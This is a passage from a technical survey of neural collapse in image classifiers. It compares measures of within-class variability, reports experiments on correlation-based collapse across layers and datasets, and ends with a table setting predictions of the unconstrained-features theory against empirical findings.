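How close a trained network appears to be to NC1 depends on the formula. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, compared the pseudoinverse measure $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^+)$, the ratio of traces, and the average of one minus the cosine between examples of the same class. They added a measure of their own, the variability collapse index:

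$$\mathrm{VCI}=1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T^{+}\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)} .$$

The index is determined by the lowest squared loss that a linear classifier can reach on the features, so multiplying the features by an invertible matrix does not change it, though this can change the older measures. If the class means differ only along the first of two axes, with $\Sigma_B=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\Sigma_W=I$, the pseudoinverse measure is 1, the ratio of traces is 2 and VCI is 0.5. Adding the second coordinate to the first, which a refitted classifier can undo, raises the pseudoinverse measure to 2 and the ratio of traces to 3 but leaves VCI at 0.5.

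Xu and Liu trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with three recipes, all reaching at least 92.1% test accuracy. The pseudoinverse measure and VCI fell during training, but the ratio of traces and the cosine measure did not fall consistently. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the scatter within classes shrank steadily in the directions that separate the class means but kept growing in the remaining directions, which explains why the measures can differ.

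That growth does not occur in the penalised model, where scatter in the ignored directions decays slowly. Xu and Liu's networks had weight decay of 0.00008 on the lower layers, so weight decay of this strength did not have the same effect as the model's penalty. This weakens the case for the equivalence that Zhu and colleagues inferred from similar curves, because their pseudoinverse measure excludes such scatter.

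VCI has the same limitation, and the pseudoinverse measure also has a numerical problem. In the ImageNet network, the 999th eigenvalue of $\Sigma_B$ was only about 0.002, and dividing by such small numbers can inflate the result. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) proposes an indicator that takes less computation, the numerical rank $\lVert H_c\rVert_F^2/\lVert H_c\rVert_2^2$ of each class's feature matrix $H_c$, averaged over classes, where $\lVert H_c\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value. It equals 1 when the features of each class coincide, but also when they lie on one ray at different distances from the origin, as in the shallow networks of Min and colleagues.

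### Correlations between units

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, looked for collapse in a different property of a layer, the correlations between its units. For each class, they computed the correlation between every pair of units over the class's examples. They kept the strongest links that connect all the units into a tree, and compared two classes by the differences between their sorted lists of link strengths. To measure variation within a class, they split its examples in half at random and compared the halves.

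In one study, fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units were trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, using squared loss and ten random starts. NC1 in the last hidden layer fell at least 300-fold, while the variation between halves of a class rose to 81, 242, 61 and 14 times its initial value on the four datasets, respectively. The distances between classes also increased, and they ended far from equal, with a standard deviation about 0.8 to 1.15 times their mean. Equal spacing would give a standard deviation of zero.

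Units that output zero for every example of a class account for part of this. By the end, 24% to 56% of the last layer's units were inactive for a given class, and classes with different numbers of inactive units automatically look far apart. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto kept only units that were inactive for fewer than 20% of classes, the variation within classes still rose 47-fold or more on the three ten-class datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR10, however, the distance between classes only returned to its initial value. On CIFAR100, 161 units remained, too few for a reliable comparison.

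These results depart from an analogy with NC1 and NC2, not from the properties themselves. Computing a correlation involves subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so if every deviation within a class shrank a thousandfold, the NC1 measure would fall a millionfold but every correlation would stay the same. The rise therefore concerns the pattern of the small scatter that remains, and the unconstrained-features model makes no prediction about that pattern.

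The theory predicts that in the best non-negative features, each unit responds to at most one class, so with ten classes at least 90% of units would be inactive for an average class. The measured share of inactive units on the ten-class datasets was 24% to 29%, so the networks had moved in the predicted direction, but many units still responded to more than one class.

### Predictions and findings

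| Prediction | Finding | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Any optimiser that escapes saddles of the penalised loss reaches collapse | SGD, Adam and L-BFGS approach it; AdamW can reach NC1 and NC2 but not NC3 | ResNet18 on two datasets; ResNet9 and VGG9 on three; Adam and AdamW also with ResNet50 on ImageNet |
| A feature penalty can replace weight decay on the lower layers | Similar collapse curves and test accuracy, but scatter in ignored directions can grow under ordinary weight decay | ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10; ResNet50 on ImageNet |
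| Without weight decay, collapse proceeds very slowly | Still far weaker after 2,000 epochs than with weight decay after 200 | ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, SGD |
| Stronger weight decay speeds up collapse | Tenfold more roughly halved the squared-loss phase; fifty times more left NC1 at 0.03 | Five-layer network on MNIST, Adam |
| Weak weight decay barely affects feature length | Holds within one network and dataset; the length itself varies from 0.9 to 5.9 across pairings | Fully connected network and ResNet-20 on three datasets |
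| Non-negative class means share no active units | Units become more selective, but most stay active for several classes | Six-layer ReLU networks on four datasets, squared loss |
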